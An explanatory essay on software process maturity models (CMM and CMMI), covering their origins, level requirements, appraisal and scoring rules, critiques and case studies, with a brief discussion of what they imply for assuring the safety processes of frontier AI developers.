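# Process maturity models in software engineering and their lessons for AI safety assurance

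## Why software buyers began to rate their suppliers' processes

A process maturity model is a scheme for grading an organisation on how it works rather than what it makes. Trained examiners visit a company, read its documents, interview its staff and compare what they find with a published list of practices. They then give the company a grade, usually from 1 to 5. The best-known scheme is the Capability Maturity Model for Software (CMM). The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it for the US Department of Defense between 1986 and 1993. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), is still in use and covers much more than software.

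### Seventeen late projects

In the mid-1980s the Department of Defense was buying more software every year and getting much of it late. The Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put spending on software for mission-critical systems at about $9 billion in 1985 and projected that it would reach $30 billion a year by 1990. Its task force on military software, led by the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, concluded that the big problems were managerial, not technical. It also remarked that few fields had so wide a gap between the best current practice and the average. A buyer could therefore benefit from identifying the better firms before signing a contract.

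In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed how 25 Defense Department programme offices judged technical risk and found deficiencies, according to the *Software Capability Evaluation (SCE) Version 2.0 Implementation Guide* (1994) from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). That same year Watts Humphrey joined the SEI after a long career at IBM. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, he recalled that the Air Force was unhappy with the young institute and had sent it a list of ten things to do, the first of which was to help with buying software.

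The people who ran Air Force procurement told Humphrey about a study of 17 major software purchases. All 17 were late, by about 75% on average as he remembered it, so a four-year contract took seven years. When he asked how they had picked the 17, they said these were all of their large systems. He told them "you don't have a selection problem", since no method of choosing would find a good contractor when every one was failing.

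These are one man's memories of a study he believed was classified, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the exchange shows two aims that have been mixed together ever since. The Air Force wanted a way to choose among suppliers, while Humphrey thought the suppliers needed to improve. He proposed a project that could serve both aims by working out what distinguishes people who do good software work and turning the answer into questions.

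His rule was that a practice should go on the list of questions only if there was evidence linking it with good performance. He conceded that hardly anyone had such evidence, and that the only real evidence was what he had seen at IBM, chiefly on the OS/360 operating system, where his teams had introduced practices and measured the difference. The first list, of about 100 questions, therefore rested largely on experience at one company. An early trial covered some 35 projects in ten organisations, and Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, reported that the five levels described those organisations reasonably well. This tested whether the levels fit the organisations, but not whether organisations with better grades deliver better software, which is harder to test.

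### An idea from the factory

The theory behind the questions came from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart set out the principles of statistical quality control in the 1930s, and W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran developed them further. Humphrey describes a process as under statistical control when repeating the work in roughly the same way gives roughly the same result. A process must reach that state before anyone can improve it in an orderly way, and from then on only changing the process itself will consistently improve the results.

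Humphrey wrote that, as a rule of thumb, a programmer needs one to four hours to find and fix a bug by inspecting code and 15 to 20 hours by testing the finished system, though he admitted that there was little published data. If that is anywhere near right, a firm that relies on testing to catch its mistakes spends several times as long fixing them as it would if it caught them earlier by inspection.

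He thought these ideas applied to software as much as to cameras or steel, though he granted there were important differences. For example, a steelworks repeats the same job thousands of times, whereas a defence contractor may build a given system only once.

The five steps have a separate origin in Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, which set out a grid of five stages that companies pass through as they adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. Humphrey brought it to the SEI and added the idea of maturity levels. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) recounts this history and supplies most of the vocabulary.

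### The terms

A software process is the set of activities, methods and practices that people use to develop and maintain software and the plans, designs and test cases that go with it. Process maturity is how far an organisation defines, follows, measures and improves its ways of working. Paulk and colleagues similarly define a mature process as "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". Including "effective" is awkward because it makes effectiveness part of what maturity means, when a buyer would like to find out whether mature processes are effective.

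A maturity level is a grade from 1 to 5 for an organisation or part of one. The scale is ordinal: Level 4 ranks above Level 2, but it does not stand for twice as much of anything. Each level above the first requires a number of process areas, which are groups of related practices. Configuration management, for instance, is the process area concerned with keeping control of every version of the code and documents. (The CMM's term was "key process area", and CMMI since version 2.0 has used "practice area".)

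An appraisal compares an organisation's practices with the model through a structured examination of documents and staff interviews. Its result applies to an organisational unit, the part of the company that the examiners covered. In a large company, that could be a site, a profit centre or everyone under one senior manager, so two appraisals of the same firm can differ simply because they covered different parts of it.

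Paulk and colleagues also distinguished process capability, the range of results one can expect from following a process, from process performance, the result a project actually gets. Buyers can easily overlook this difference. A rating is a claim about capability, and a team working with unfamiliar technology may fall well short of what its organisation can normally do.

### From questionnaire to CMMI

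Humphrey published the five-level framework in June 1987. The questionnaire followed in September, in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987). It gave defence buyers a set of yes-or-no questions and a rule for turning the answers into a level. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does engineering work for the government, helped write it.

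Paulk and colleagues later complained that too many people had mistaken the questionnaire for the whole model. The SEI responded by writing the model out at length. *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1991) described version 1.0, which appeared in August 1991, and about 200 software professionals attended a workshop on it the following April. Version 1.1, a modest revision, appeared in February 1993 and became the standard text.

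According to Paulk, a second version of the CMM was nearly finished in 1997 when work on it stopped in favour of a single model, CMMI, that would join software engineering with systems engineering and product development. The first CMMI models came out around 2000. Carnegie Mellon later moved CMMI from the SEI to a separate body, the CMMI Institute, which in 2016 became part of ISACA, a professional association best known for its work on IT auditing. Version 2.0 followed, then version 3.0 in 2023. The CMMI Institute now lists eight domains in which an organisation can seek a rating, including development, data, security and safety. It tells buyers to stop citing the old CMM or CMMI 1.3 in tenders because ratings against those versions are no longer valid.

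### Who required ratings, and of whom

The Defense Department, as a customer, was the main force behind the ratings. By 1998 its acquisition rules required programme offices to select contractors with a mature software engineering capability. *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection* (1998), a planning document for defence buyers, reports that different agencies were evaluating the same contractors so often that the department had begun to keep a shared store of results.

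By 2002, contractors on major systems such as weapons needed "CMM Level 3 equivalence", and a bidder without it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002). Civilian agencies were far less strict, even on projects worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Lloyd Mosemann, a former deputy assistant secretary of the Air Force who by then worked for a large contractor, thought the rule too narrow because it did not cover the typical defence IT project of around $100 million, where most of the failures were. He pointed out that almost every large contractor had at least one unit at Level 4 or above, but less mature units still wrote most of the department's software. Programme managers did not insist that the unit doing the work hold the rating.

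By 2002 the ratings had spread well beyond defence. The SEI's count of participating organisations rose from 156 in 1993 to 1,638 in March 2002, while the share that were government agencies or their contractors fell from 65% to 31%. The SEI did not vouch for individual ratings. Its spokesman told Route Fifty that it could confirm that an authorised assessor and a trained team had done the work, but had to avoid any statement that might look like certifying the result.

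### Two uses of a rating

A firm can use an appraisal to find out what to fix, or an outsider can use one to decide how to treat the firm. The two appraisals may look much the same, but the people being appraised have quite different reasons to be frank.

Humphrey had seen this at IBM, where his group ran early assessments of the company's own laboratories. Managers at the first laboratory did not want to take part, and agreed only after his team spent a day promising that the findings would stay within the laboratory. In an interview that InformIT published, he said the effect was marvellous, because people focused on the problems and wanted to solve them.

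The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) kept two methods. In a "software process assessment", a team drawn wholly or partly from the organisation itself looked for weaknesses and recommended remedies. In a "software capability evaluation", four to six outsiders spent about three days at a bidder's site and reported strengths and weaknesses to the buyer, without recommendations. According to the SEI's guide, the two had to differ because staff have no obvious reason to mislead colleagues who are trying to help, but will present their organisation in the best possible light to evaluators, since their livelihoods may depend on the outcome. An assessment team therefore need not check every statement against documents, while an evaluation team has to verify what it hears. The SEI advised buyers not to use assessment data to choose contractors.

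Humphrey had given a more general warning in June 1987 that process data becomes less reliable when managers use it to judge individuals or teams. He compared the problem to the Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to testify against themselves. He was writing about measurements inside a firm, but his reasoning extends easily to a grade on which a contract depends. Three months later, he and his colleagues published a questionnaire to produce such grades.

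Humphrey and colleagues made the assessment questions public so that contractors could prepare for them. They expected that firms would improve by preparing and that the armed services would reward them with work. This reasoning holds if firms prepare by adopting the practices, but the buyer gains nothing if they only tidy up their paperwork before the visit.

### Four inferences

Suppose an outsider goes easier on a firm because of its rating. That decision rests on four inferences:

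1. The examiners saw how the firm really works, and not a performance put on for their visit.
2. The rating is a fair summary of what they saw.
3. Good practice yields good products.
4. The outsider may therefore check the firm or its products less.

All four have to hold. A firm that only wants to improve needs much less. It can ignore the grade and use the list of weaknesses, and if a recommended practice is useless, it will probably notice on its own projects.

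The SEI openly treated the third inference as a premise. Humphrey and colleagues listed first among their assumptions that a software product's quality stems "in large part" from the quality of the process behind it, and the 1994 guide repeats this. The guide also gives a decent argument for looking at process, based on how novel military systems tend to be. The Air Force Studies Board had called a system "precedented" if its requirements were stable and close to those of an earlier system, its design was already known, and its engineers worked well together and had built something similar. Most Air Force systems failed at least one of these conditions. A contractor's past products are therefore a poor predictor of its next one, and the buyer does better to ask how the contractor copes with new demands. For example, if a project will need 50 programmers in the Ada language, a traditional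 review counts the Ada programmers on the payroll, while an evaluation looks at how the firm would train the rest. This argument is a reason to expect process to matter, but it is not evidence that ratings predict results.

The SEI never recommended that buyers examine a product less because its supplier had a maturity rating. The guide presents an evaluation as an addition to the buyer's other enquiries, and lists past performance, software safety analysis, testing and reliability among the things that an evaluation does not cover and a buyer may need to look at separately. The Level 3 rule came a little closer to this, since a bidder with the rating did not have to write a risk plan, but the department would still receive the software and could test it against the contract.

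The step might tempt a regulator of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each new model differs from the last, much as each weapons system did, and tests on a finished model cover only some of what it might do. A thorough review of every release could take more expert staff than an agency has. A developer's ways of working probably change more slowly than its models do, and officials can examine them before a model exists. A maturity model describes what an organisation should achieve but not how, so officials can use one without dictating technical methods. Current proposals to lighten the legal burden on developers with good safety processes have much the same appeal and depend on the same four inferences.

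## What each maturity level requires

The link between good practice and good products depends partly on which practices earn a firm its grade. Paulk and colleagues group the 52 goals in version 1.1 of the CMM into 18 process areas. A firm reaches a level when examiners judge, from its documents and staff, that it meets every goal at that level and below.

| Level | Name | Process areas in CMM 1.1 |
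|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | None |
| 2 | Repeatable | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking and oversight; subcontract management; quality assurance; configuration management |
| 3 | Defined | Organisation process focus; organisation process definition; training programme; integrated software management; software product engineering; intergroup coordination; peer reviews |
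| 4 | Managed | Quantitative process management; software quality management |
| 5 | Optimizing | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management |

### Levels 1 to 3

Level 1 has no requirements, and a firm stays there until it meets the goals of Level 2. Paulk and colleagues write that a typical Level 1 firm improvises, and that in a crisis it drops its planned procedures and goes back to coding and testing. They grant that such firms often make products that work, though late and over budget. Results depend on particular people. A forceful manager may resist the pressure to take shortcuts, but that discipline is lost when the manager leaves.

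At Level 2 a firm begins to manage its projects. It bases plans on the results of similar past projects, tracks cost and schedule against the plan, and acts when a project departs from it. The project planning area, for example, has three goals: the firm documents its estimates, it documents its plans and commitments, and the people affected agree to their commitments. Under quality assurance, someone checks objectively whether a project follows its own standards and reports to senior management any breach the project cannot resolve. Projects in the same firm may still work quite differently.

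Level 2 includes almost no requirements for how to design or write software. Technical staff may find it easier to start with engineering methods, but Paulk and colleagues argue that a firm without management discipline will abandon those methods as soon as a project runs late.

At Level 3 the organisation writes down one standard process, covering engineering as well as management, and each project adapts it. This is the first level to cover design, coding, testing and peer reviews, in which colleagues check each other's designs and code for defects. The organisation also trains people for their roles and collects what projects learn so that others can use it. Senior managers can now follow the tasks between a project's milestones, whereas at Level 2 they could see its state only at the milestones themselves.

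### Goals, practices and institutionalisation

Firms must meet the goals, but they do not have to follow the practices listed under them. For example, one planning goal requires the firm to document its estimates for use in planning and tracking. One practice listed under it is to estimate the software's size using a written procedure, and the detailed guidance suggests using data from past projects, recording assumptions and reviewing the result. A firm that meets the goal another way still satisfies the model, so examiners have to use a good deal of judgment.

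Paulk and colleagues sort the practices under five headings. One covers the work itself, and the other four cover management's commitment, the resources and training people need, measurement, and checks that staff follow the process. These four are meant to institutionalise the work, which means embedding it firmly enough to survive staff changes and deadlines. A team that stops reviewing its code when the schedule slips has adopted peer reviews but has not institutionalised them.

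Whether a practice survives a crisis may be the most valuable thing an outsider could learn from a rating, since shortcuts are most tempting under pressure. It is also hard to observe, because examiners can read a policy or a training record at any time, but here they need evidence from a project that has been through a crisis.

### Level 4, with a worked example

The SEI calls Levels 4 and 5 "high maturity". At Level 4 the firm measures its processes and products across all projects, learns the normal range of results, and investigates results outside it. The theory distinguishes common causes of variation, which are always present in a process, from special causes that come and go, such as an untrained team or an unusually difficult module. A control chart plots results over time, with limits that help to separate the two.

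Suppose a firm's code inspections find 8 defects per thousand lines on average, and the next batch of code is 4 thousand lines long. The firm expects 32 defects. If defects turn up independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of 32, or about 5.7 defects. Spread over 4 thousand lines, that is about 1.4 per thousand. Control charts usually put the limits three standard deviations either side of the average:

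8 ± 3 × √(8/4) ≈ 8 ± 4.2, or about 3.8 to 12.2 defects per thousand lines.

A batch with 6 or 11 defects per thousand lines needs no investigation. A batch with 2 falls below the lower limit, so the firm investigates. The code may be unusually clean, or the inspectors may have rushed. The chart doesn't show which, so someone has to find out how long the inspectors spent and how they worked. The limits also depend on batch size. For a batch of only a thousand lines, the lower limit would fall below zero, and a reading of 2 would not prompt an investigation.

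High defect counts are just as ambiguous. Jalote and Saxena's *Optimum Control Limits for Employing Statistical Process Control in Software Process* describes one firm that traced excess defects to new coding standards and trained its programmers in them. In another case, the module was defect-prone and needed redesign, another inspection or more testing.

Jalote and Saxena note that with normally distributed data, a point will fall outside three-standard-deviation limits by chance only 0.27% of the time. Manufacturers accept such wide limits partly because stopping a production line is expensive. Stopping a software process costs little, and managers also use the chart to catch bad modules, so they suggest that tighter limits may suit inspections better, though these would produce more false alarms. Real inspection data can also depart from the assumptions. According to CMCrossroads' *Statistical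 Process Control (SPC) for Software Inspections*, a summary of a presentation, many charts fail because they don't allow for skewed data.

A more basic problem is that the control limits come from the firm's own record, so a process can be under statistical control, and therefore predictable, but still perform badly. For example, inspectors who have always missed most of the defects will produce a steady chart.

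The use of statistics varied even among firms with the highest ratings. *The 2001 High Maturity Workshop* (Paulk and Chrissis, 2002) reports preliminary survey answers from 41 of the 132 organisations then known to have reached Level 4 or 5. Most used control charts in requirements, design, coding and testing, but only some used confidence intervals or hypothesis tests. The SEI's guidebook *Practical Software Measurement* (1997) opens with two quality specialists' complaint that many people in charge of improvement cannot explain what it means for a process to be in control.

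### Level 5

A Level 5 firm tries to shift the normal range that a Level 4 firm works to stay within. In the example, where readings normally fall between 3.8 and 12.2 defects per thousand lines, it would ask why programmers leave an average of 8 at all. If many came from misread specifications, it might change how it writes them, try the change on one project and see whether the average fell. This work belongs to the defect prevention area, and technology change management applies the same approach to new tools. Both areas depend on Level 4, because a firm has to know its normal variation to judge whether a better result is due to the change or to chance.

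Paulk and colleagues predicted three benefits as firms climb the scale. If ten projects of similar size are due on 1 May, the average delivery date should move closer to 1 May, the dates should bunch more tightly around it, and eventually the firm should be able to promise an earlier date. They acknowledged that in 1993 too few organisations had reached Levels 4 and 5 to support general conclusions. They therefore defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries, which made them closer to a hypothesis than to a description of what successful software firms did.

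### What CMMI changed

CMMI kept the five levels but, rather confusingly, renamed Level 2 "Managed" and Level 4 "Quantitatively Managed". Version 1.3 of the model for development has 22 process areas. Measurement became an area of its own at Level 2, and risk management at Level 3. The CMM's single area for engineering work was split into separate areas for developing requirements, designing a solution, integrating the parts, verification, and validation. Peer reviews became part of verification.

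At Level 4, firms gained some explicit discretion over what to manage statistically. Slides by Florence, of the MITRE Corporation, describe a CMMI goal that a project statistically manage "selected sub-processes". A Level 4 rating therefore does not mean that a firm has everything important under statistical control.

CMMI offered two ways to report results. In the "staged" form, examiners gave the whole organisational unit one maturity level. In the "continuous" form, they rated each process area separately on a scale of capability levels. A firm with excellent configuration management but poor project planning would be at Level 1 in the staged form, while the continuous form would show both the strength and the weakness.

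A buyer with a particular worry would seem better served by the second form. But Judah Mogilensky, a lead appraiser whose working paper Paulk and Chrissis published, feared that it encouraged people to see process areas as unconnected. Mogilensky saw a maturity level as a pattern of behaviour across an organisation. This seems partly right, since good peer reviews will not last long in a firm that plans badly. Still, the two forms serve different purposes, and a single grade hides detail that a buyer may need. Bill Curtis, a co-author of the CMM, reports that the SEI trained evaluators to compare bidders' strengths and weaknesses rather than score levels, although the Defense Department later wrote a level into its rules.

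### What the model leaves out

Paulk and colleagues say the CMM does not address several things that are crucial to a project's success. It does not cover expertise in particular fields, such as avionics or banking, or recommend specific technologies. It covers training, but not how to hire, motivate and keep able people. They add that following the model "does not guarantee that software products will be successfully built".

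A maturity rating does not show that a firm is building the right product. At Level 2, the firm and its customer agree on requirements and control changes to them, but if they agree on the wrong requirements, a mature firm may build the wrong product well and on time. CMMI's validation area reduces this risk by having firms check that a product serves its intended use in its intended setting. Even so, an outsider can learn from the rating only that the firm has a way of checking, not how a given product did when checked.

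The model sets no fixed standard of product quality either. One peer review goal is that the firm identifies and removes defects, but the model does not specify how many may remain. At Level 4 the firm must set measurable quality goals and track its progress towards them, but it chooses the goals, so two firms with very different defect rates could both deserve a Level 4 rating.

### An attempt to add safety

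At least one large buyer was concerned that CMMI did not cover safety. The Defence Materiel Organisation, part of Australia's Department of Defence, was using CMMI to judge the risks of dealing with particular suppliers. It developed an extension called +SAFE with researchers at the University of Queensland, and the SEI published a version of it as *+SAFE, V1.2* (Defence Materiel Organisation, 2007).

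CMMI classifies its goals as "required", its practices as "expected" and everything else as "informative". It needed the extension because the required and expected parts did not mention safety, and the informative parts barely did. A supplier could therefore earn a good rating and still be poor at safety work.

+SAFE added two process areas. Safety management covers safety plans, incident monitoring, and suppliers whose work affects safety. Safety engineering has five goals: identifying hazards, assessing their risks, setting safety requirements, designing to meet them, and supporting the decision to accept the product. Its practices include a hazard log, independent evaluations, and a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe.

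The Defence Materiel Organisation wanted ordinary CMMI appraisers to use the extension after a short course, so it supplied more examples and explanation than usual and told teams to bring in specialists where needed. This made safety appraisals easier to staff but limited what the appraisals could establish. The document states that an appraisal is not an assessment of the product, and that appraisers do not judge whether a project's decisions are correct, including its decision on whether the product is safety-critical.

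That exclusion matters because the guidelines drop the goals on risk assessment, safety requirements and safe design if a project looks for hazards and concludes that its product is not safety-related. A project that overlooks a serious hazard may therefore be appraised against fewer goals than one that finds it. The appraisers do not set out to catch this mistake, though the independent evaluations that +SAFE expects might.

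+SAFE calls safety methods "appropriate" instead of using CMMI's word "effective" because, according to its glossary, there was "currently little quantitative evidence" that the methods in safety standards achieved their targets. An appraiser could confirm that a firm used methods that experts accept, but not that the methods worked.

A rival process assessment standard had the same problem. In a safety extension to that standard, ISO/IEC (2011) acknowledged that its existing models were not a sufficient basis for assessing the development of complex safety-related systems. CMMI now includes a set of safety practices, and the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Safety* page lists "the highest possible level of product safety" among the benefits, a much bolder claim than the Australians made.

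### Objections to the model itself

Other critics thought the CMM was wrong about software in general. James Bach, who worked on software processes at Borland, a company that sold packaged programs, complained in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994) that the model was based only on the experience of knowledgeable people and had no formal theory behind it, so any model built by other knowledgeable people had an equal claim. Curtis replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that the theory came from Deming and Juran, and that nobody can improve a process without first being able to repeat it. A golf instructor, for example, cannot help a beginner who never swings the same way twice. The comparison suits code inspections, which a firm may hold hundreds of times a year, better than whole projects.

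Bach also found the evidence thin. Reports of success with the CMM might only show that people do better when they work together on anything, and nobody had compared it with other models under controlled conditions. Failures were seldom reported. Curtis cited a growing number of case studies and said that the SEI would gladly run a controlled experiment but had found few volunteers for the control group. That is a fair reason for not having run the experiment, but the evidence it would have provided was still missing. Curtis also blamed most failed improvement programmes on poor execution, which makes it hard to count any failure as evidence against the model. Larger statistical studies came later.

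Bach's main evidence was the success of firms that the model ranked lowest. Microsoft, Apple, Lotus and Borland rarely managed their requirements documents as formally as Level 2 demands, so Bach thought they would all be at Level 1, the same level as any failed start-up. Curtis questioned how successful the industry was. Most of the companies in personal computer magazines of 1983 and 1984 had since disappeared, and the survivors were notorious for late deliveries and for defects that their licences disclaimed responsibility for. The CMM was for established organisations whose customers expected reliable products on the promised date.

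Bach and Curtis disagreed partly because Bach had innovation and sales in mind, while Curtis was thinking of reliability and punctuality. Curtis's criteria are more relevant to a buyer of weapons or medical equipment, and Bach allowed that the model might suit government contracting. But Bach was right that Level 1 groups together very different firms. A low rating shows that a firm lacks certain formal practices, but its staff may still get good results without them.

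Bach also had a high-maturity counterexample in IBM, which reportedly scored well but made a mess of a huge air traffic control project for the Federal Aviation Administration. Curtis answered that IBM officials themselves blamed the trouble on bypassing many of the standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. This defends the processes but undermines the rating, because institutionalised practices are supposed to survive deadlines. If IBM's did not, its maturity rating was misleading.

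Bach accused the model of treating individual excellence as unimportant. Curtis said that it dealt with coordination among talented staff, and that the SEI was building a separate model for recruiting and developing them. They came closest to agreeing about what Bach called "level envy", the pursuit of a higher grade in place of better work. Curtis had heard executives chant "Level 5 by 1995!" and admitted that assessment answers become "canned" under such pressure. By 1999 Bach had softened a little. He thought the CMM was useful as a list of issues to consider, but still harmful as a philosophy of good engineering.

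Critics also doubted that Level 5 was a sensible goal for most firms. A decade after the model appeared, only a handful of organisations had reached Level 5, and much of the world's best-known commercial software came from firms at Level 3 or below. Buyers asked for Level 3, which gave suppliers little reason to go further. Paulk and colleagues also expected organisations to need several years to reach Level 2 and about two more for each level after that. The same critics accepted that the upper levels might be worthwhile for teams whose software could kill people.

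Curtis's position was similar. He held that a firm should base its targets on its customers' needs, and his leading example of advanced process control was the team that wrote the Space Shuttle's onboard software. If both sides are right, many firms are sensible to stop at Level 3, and a Level 3 rating would not be enough to tell whether a firm had chosen to stop there or had been unable to go further.

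## How an appraisal turns evidence into a rating

An appraisal team makes many small judgements about how people in a firm work, and fixed rules then reduce these to a single number, the maturity rating. *CMM Appraisal Framework, Version 1.0* (Masters and Bothwell, 1995) sets out the rules for the CMM, and CMMI works in much the same way. The early steps require a great deal of judgement, but once the team has rated the process areas, the level follows automatically.

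### Choosing where to look

The sponsor, who commissions the appraisal, first agrees with the team leader which organisational unit the rating will apply to and which process areas the team will examine. The team cannot study everything in the unit, so it selects sites, projects and people that should represent the rest.

These samples are small. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) analysed 676 CMM appraisals that teams reported to the SEI between January 2000 and April 2002. The median appraisal covered four projects and included group interviews with about 30 practitioners. A unit that runs 40 projects may therefore be rated on a tenth of them, and its rating can depend heavily on who picks the four. Under the SEI's 1987 method, the evaluators and the contractor agreed on the projects in advance, so the contractor could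 put forward its best work.

Teams can also leave out a process area that does not apply to the unit. About three-quarters of the organisations in Jung and Goldenson's data had no rating for subcontract management, presumably because many did not subcontract software.

### Collecting and checking evidence

In a typical CMM appraisal, the team interviews project leaders first, then middle managers, then groups of practitioners, and pools its notes after each round. Nobody is in the same practitioners' group as their boss. The team then presents draft findings to the people it interviewed so they can correct mistakes before it rates anything.

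Masters and Bothwell give several rules for deciding when to believe an observation. It should have support from more than one session, because people in a group interview may be swayed by what others say. The team should trust people who do a job over those who manage it from a distance, and records of the work over instructions for doing it. For example, a policy that requires peer reviews is weak evidence, and the notes of an actual review, listing the defects that colleagues found, are much better. For every goal, documents must support at least some of what the team observed.

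Masters and Bothwell add that a lack of documents often confirms a weakness. This makes sense if the aim is to find practices that will continue after the current staff leave, but it counts against a firm whose people do good work and write little down.

The team must also keep its sources confidential. It avoids attributing findings to individuals in its reports, and it may destroy its notes afterwards. This should make staff more willing to talk, but it also means an outsider who doubts a finding cannot trace it back to the evidence.

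### From practices to a level

Under the Software Engineering Institute's appraisal handbook (2001), a CMMI team first grades, or "characterises", each practice, then rates goals, decides which process areas the unit satisfies, and finally determines a maturity level. In version 1.2 of CMMI, the team graded practices using three kinds of evidence. A direct artefact is something the practice exists to produce, such as a project plan. An indirect artefact is a by-product, such as the minutes of a planning meeting, and an affirmation is a statement by staff.

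| Grade | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | An adequate direct artefact, something else that confirms it, and no weaknesses |
| Largely implemented | The same, but with one or more weaknesses |
| Partially implemented | Signs of the practice without an adequate direct artefact, or an adequate artefact that nothing else confirms |
| Not implemented | No adequate direct artefact and no other evidence |

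The top two grades allow the team to rate the process area as satisfied. In the CMM, teams could sample practices instead of grading every one, but they had to reach consensus on a rating for every goal in scope.

A unit satisfies a process area only if it satisfies all of that area's goals. Its maturity level is the highest level for which it satisfies every applicable process area at that level and below.

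Strength in one area therefore cannot make up for weakness in another. Of the CMM's 52 goals, 20 belong to Level 2. A firm that meets 51 goals but misses one of those 20 is at Level 1, the same as a firm that meets none. The rule is this strict because each level is supposed to build on the ones below it. It also stops a firm from reaching a higher level by satisfying only the easy areas. Even so, Masters and Bothwell required ratings only for goals and process areas, and made the maturity level rating optional because it gives "minimal visibility" into a firm's process.

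The rule is also less strict than it looks. Masters and Bothwell accepted that hardly any firm follows every practice on every project all the time, so a team may find weaknesses and still rate a goal as satisfied if it judges them insignificant. When the team makes that judgment, it already knows how one unsatisfied goal will affect the rating. Masters and Bothwell also advised that a team without enough data should finish the appraisal without giving a rating.

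### California's court system

Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011) gives an unusually full view of a CMMI appraisal because it contains the detailed findings as well as the result. The appraisal covered a project to build one case management system for all of California's trial courts. Deloitte Consulting had been working on the project since June 2007. By August 2011, about 350 people were on the project, and the system had about 6 million lines of code and was in acceptance testing.

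Serious quality problems, discovered around the start of 2010, had delayed the project by about a year. Before three courts began to use the system, the courts' administrators wanted to know whether significant problems remained. The appraisal had the narrower aim of establishing whether Deloitte had used appropriate processes to develop the software.

Four appraisers spent five days on site. The organisational unit was the project itself, so they did not have to choose among projects. They examined 17 process areas from Levels 2 and 3 and made 336 judgements about individual practices. They found 255 practices fully implemented, 27 largely implemented and 54 partially implemented. Deloitte had implemented every practice at least partially. The project had fully or largely implemented 84% of the practices, but it did not achieve Level 3.

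The model repeats twelve practices in every process area to institutionalise the work, and these account for 204 of the 336 judgements. Much of the trouble came from these practices. The appraisers singled out three: monitoring how well each process is working, auditing whether staff follow it, and collecting lessons for improvement. Deloitte had audited the project's processes in about 2008, then stopped for several years and resumed only recently. Managers had set thresholds for acting when the schedule slipped, but there was little sign that they used them.

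These findings are some evidence that an appraisal can reveal whether practices survive a crisis. The appraisers could see from gaps in the revision histories that the project had abandoned formal document control at some point. They also thought that a lack of formal milestone reviews in the early phases had let problems carry over into later ones, where they cost more to fix. But the appraisers already knew that the project had failed, which made the bad habits behind the failure easier to find than they would have been beforehand.

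Configuration management shows how strict the combination rule can be. The appraisers thought the project generally did this well, with good tools and frequent meetings to approve changes, and they rated the risk to the business as low. But they did not consider the area satisfied, mainly because they had seen too little evidence of routine audits. Configuration management belongs to Level 2, so on a strict reading this alone would leave the project at Level 1. Deloitte had also handed over much of the evidence late, and the appraisers remarked that better preparation could have improved its performance in this area.

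The appraisers estimated that fixing the recurring weaknesses would raise the number of satisfied process areas to 12. The other five would still have kept the project from Level 3.

The appraisers also gave separate risk ratings, which were probably more useful to the courts than the missed level. They rated the risk high in three areas, all involving measurement or the use of data to plan and manage the project, and low in twelve, including design, verification and validation. But the courts had asked whether the software still had serious faults. The team could report only that Deloitte had a good system for finding and fixing defects, not how many were left.

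In March 2012 the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, voted to stop the statewide rollout, largely because of its cost. That decision is weak evidence about whether the appraisers were right.

### The first scoring method

The 1987 questionnaire produced a maturity level from far less information. It had 85 graded questions about working practices and 16 about technology, such as whether programmers used interactive debuggers. The technology questions did not count towards the level. Each graded question belonged to one of Levels 2 to 5, and asterisks marked the more important questions.

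To reach Level 2, a project needed "yes" answers to at least 80% of all the Level 2 questions and at least 90% of those marked with asterisks. For Level 3, the evaluators pooled the questions from Levels 2 and 3 and applied the same percentages, and they continued this way for each higher level. A project that failed at one level could not qualify for a higher one. Humphrey and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had set these thresholds "arbitrarily", to promote consistency and objectivity.

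Level 2 had 33 questions, 12 of them with asterisks. A project therefore needed 27 "yes" answers, including 11 of the 12 with asterisks. Suppose Firm A answers "no" to only two questions, both with asterisks: whether it uses a formal procedure to estimate the size of its software, and whether first-line managers sign off on their schedules. Firm B answers "no" to six questions, only one of which has an asterisk.

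| | "Yes" answers out of 33 (27 needed) | With asterisks, out of 12 (11 needed) | Level 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 31 | 10 | No |
| Firm A with one answer changed | 32 | 11 | Yes |
| Firm B | 27 | 11 | Yes |

Firm A has four more "yes" answers than Firm B but a lower maturity level. If Firm A's engineers estimate software size using a method they all know but have never written down, the firm's level could depend on whether an evaluator counts the method as a formal procedure.

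Suppose Firm A also answers "yes" to all 52 questions at Levels 3 to 5. It now has 83 "yes" answers out of 85 but is still at Level 1, because it fails the first test. If either of its two "no" answers became a "yes", it would pass every test and move straight to Level 5. No real firm is likely to have this pattern of answers, but a scoring rule that allows such a jump is fragile.

The evaluators then averaged the levels of the projects they had examined to rate the whole organisation. A firm with one project at Level 1 and another at Level 3 would be rated Level 2, though neither project worked at that level. The later rules dropped the percentages and the averaging. They rely instead on a team's judgement of what counts as a significant weakness, which makes them less mechanical but harder for an outsider to check.

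### The argument over grading

Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined the grading method, particularly its statistical reliability, in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*. They concluded that the system was so fundamentally flawed that the SEI should abandon it rather than try to repair it.

Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in the same issue of *IEEE Software* with *Comments on 'a critical look'*. They said the SEI told its evaluators not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades, and that Bollinger and McGowan had misunderstood the purpose of the evaluations, how they worked in practice and the statistics behind the levels.

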